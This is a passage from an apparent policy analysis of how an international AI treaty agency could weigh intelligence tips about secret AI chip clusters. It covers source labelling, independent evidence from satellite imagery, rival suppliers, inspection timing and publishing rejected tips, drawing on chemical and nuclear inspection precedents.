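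The most likely accusers are also competitors of the accused. The United States had little to learn about bomb design from Iran, but American and Chinese developers could learn a lot from each other's data centres. A government might send in a tip partly to get inspectors inside, or to cause a delay. If inspectors kept 10,000 chips switched off for the full 84 hours that the chemical weapons rules allow for an inspection, the owner would lose 840,000 chip-hours, 50% more than the forbidden run would need.

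The Chemical Weapons Convention has some protection against this. According to the text published by the OPCW, the council must consider after an inspection whether the accuser abused its right to ask for one and, if so, whether the accuser should pay part of the cost. Inspectors may not be nationals of the accusing or the accused state, and staff may not take instructions from any government. But the council has not yet had to judge such a case, so nobody knows whether it would make a great power pay.

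### Rules for handling tips

Other rules might help an agency use intelligence without becoming a tool of the states that supply it. Most have a precedent in another inspectorate, but no one has tried them on AI, so the benefits and drawbacks below are arguments rather than findings.

The easiest step would be for the agency to say whether each claim rests on its own measurement, a company's records, a whistleblower, or intelligence from a member. For intelligence from members, it could add how many states supplied the material and whether its staff had seen the originals. The IAEA did some of this in 2011, so readers could tell that several claims about Iran came from a single state. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and requires a state requesting a challenge inspection to identify itself and give the information behind its concern.

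Labels of this kind could endanger people. A site with 10,000 chips does not need a large staff, so the words "a former employee" might be enough to get somebody arrested. The agency would therefore have to keep its categories broad. Suppliers would still have to disclose much less than under Russia's demand that the IAEA defend its evidence in open discussion, so governments could probably accept the labels.

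#### One independent line of evidence

A stricter rule would let the agency state a conclusion as its own only if at least one line of evidence did not depend on the accuser. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal did roughly this when they used intelligence to find witnesses. The agency could then report that its inspectors had counted 10,000 chips, while attributing any claim about a new algorithm to the state that made it.

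An AI agency would have to be careful about what counts as independent. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower. Suppose an agent gives the accuser an address, and the agency then finds cooling towers there. If almost every site with 10,000 chips has towers and only 3 per cent of other buildings do, finding them multiplies the odds that the tip is true by about 33.

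But suppose the accuser chose the warehouse by searching satellite pictures for small buildings with cooling towers. Any building it chose would then have towers, whether innocent or not, so the agency's finding them would not change the odds. To know which case applied, the agency would have to ask how the accuser found the site, which is what an intelligence service least wants to reveal. Even in the first case, 33 is too high if the most likely innocent explanation is an ordinary data centre, which also needs cooling.

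Under this rule, some true accusations would never become findings. Violators would learn which activities leave no second line of evidence, and research on a few chips would be an obvious choice. The rule seems worth this drawback because the accuser could still publish its claim under its own name, as Britain did after the Salisbury poisoning.

#### A collection budget

The agency could collect independent evidence more easily if it had money to do so. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how a private group collects such evidence from public sources. Its researchers look for a data center's address in published images, permits and other documents, then examine satellite pictures for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. They use older pictures to date the construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite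 Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as one of several ways to monitor future AI agreements.

An agency that bought its own satellite images would not have to wonder whether the accuser had blurred or selected them. The IAEA already buys such images, and the test-ban organisation runs a network of sensors. Scher and colleagues decided against giving their agency an intelligence service, but it would not need one to buy photographs and read building permits.

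Members would have to pay to be monitored, and some would resist. The agency could also use its budget more effectively to check tips than to find sites without them. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI warns that it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. The hypothetical warehouse uses a tenth of that, so an agency with similar methods would probably not have found it on its own, though it could have examined it closely once someone supplied the address.

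#### Several rival suppliers

If the agency kept in touch with the intelligence services of several states that distrust one another, one state might correct another's claims, as Russia did over Iraq in 2002.

The suppliers would have to be rivals, since allies may all be relying on the same report. But the more intelligence services took part, the more each would worry about what the others might learn from the agency's staff. The agency would have to be free to withhold one supplier's reports from another, which the draft treaty would not allow.

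It might be just as useful to keep in touch with countries that host the chip industry. South Korea could help trace memory chips, and the Netherlands could help trace the lithography machines used to make advanced processors, since only the Dutch firm ASML makes those machines. Sharing these industrial records would not expose a spy. But both countries are close American partners, so China might not accept their information as independent confirmation.

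#### A right of reply

An innocent owner could often disprove an accusation quickly. A cryptocurrency miner, for example, could let the agency in and show that the machines were not AI chips. The accused may also know facts that the accuser has left out.

This could take too long. The chemical convention gives a state 10 days to answer a request for clarification, and in that time the invented chips could pass the training limit four times. A guilty owner who received an early letter could also delete the logs. The convention avoids this delay by letting an accuser request an inspection without waiting for the answer. The accused state then responds mostly after the inspection. It sees the draft report and can ask the staff to leave out confidential data, and the director-general sends the state's comments to every member with the final version.

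That order would suit AI even better than chemicals. The agency could send inspectors to watch the exits and ask for an explanation once they were in place. But an innocent state would be embarrassed by an inspection before it could explain itself, so the agency would need to keep the first visit quiet. That is difficult under the convention, because the whole council is told where the inspectors are going.

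#### Sending nothing back

The case for a one-way rule, like the one the UN adopted after UNSCOM, is stronger in AI because inspectors may see very valuable information. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, and an inspector could memorize one and take it home.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule on observers is a poor model for an AI agency. It lets the accusing state send an observer, who may stay in touch with that state's embassy throughout the inspection and whom the inspectors must keep informed of their findings. The accused state may refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal. Under such a rule, a Chinese observer in an American data centre, or an American observer in a Chinese one, could do much the same work as a spy.

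Software might reduce what inspectors learn. Scher describes AI systems that would read a company's code and report only what bore on the agreement, though both sides would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the system or tricked it. If the site was secret, even just confirming the tip to the accuser would confirm a target. It would be safer to make the accuser wait for the published report like everyone else, although that would leave it unsure whether its source was any good.

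#### Publishing the tips that failed

If the agency published the tips it had rejected, outsiders could better judge how far to trust its endorsements. The IAEA did this with the Niger letters, but its 2014 account of its procedures gave no figures for rejected tips. Governments would also be less likely to submit weak tips to harass a competitor if they expected rejections to become public.

The agency would need to define "failed" carefully. If inspectors found no chips in the warehouse, the tip might have been false, or the chips might have been moved before the inspectors arrived. If the agency announced that it had found nothing, a guilty state would learn that its concealment had worked. Suppliers of tips might also stop cooperating if they expected to be humiliated.

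Most of these drawbacks would shrink if the agency waited a year and published totals: how many tips it received, how many it could test, and how many it judged true, false or undecided. It could name a case if the accused asked to be cleared. But only a few states can find a hidden data centre in a rival's territory, so readers might still guess whose tips had failed.
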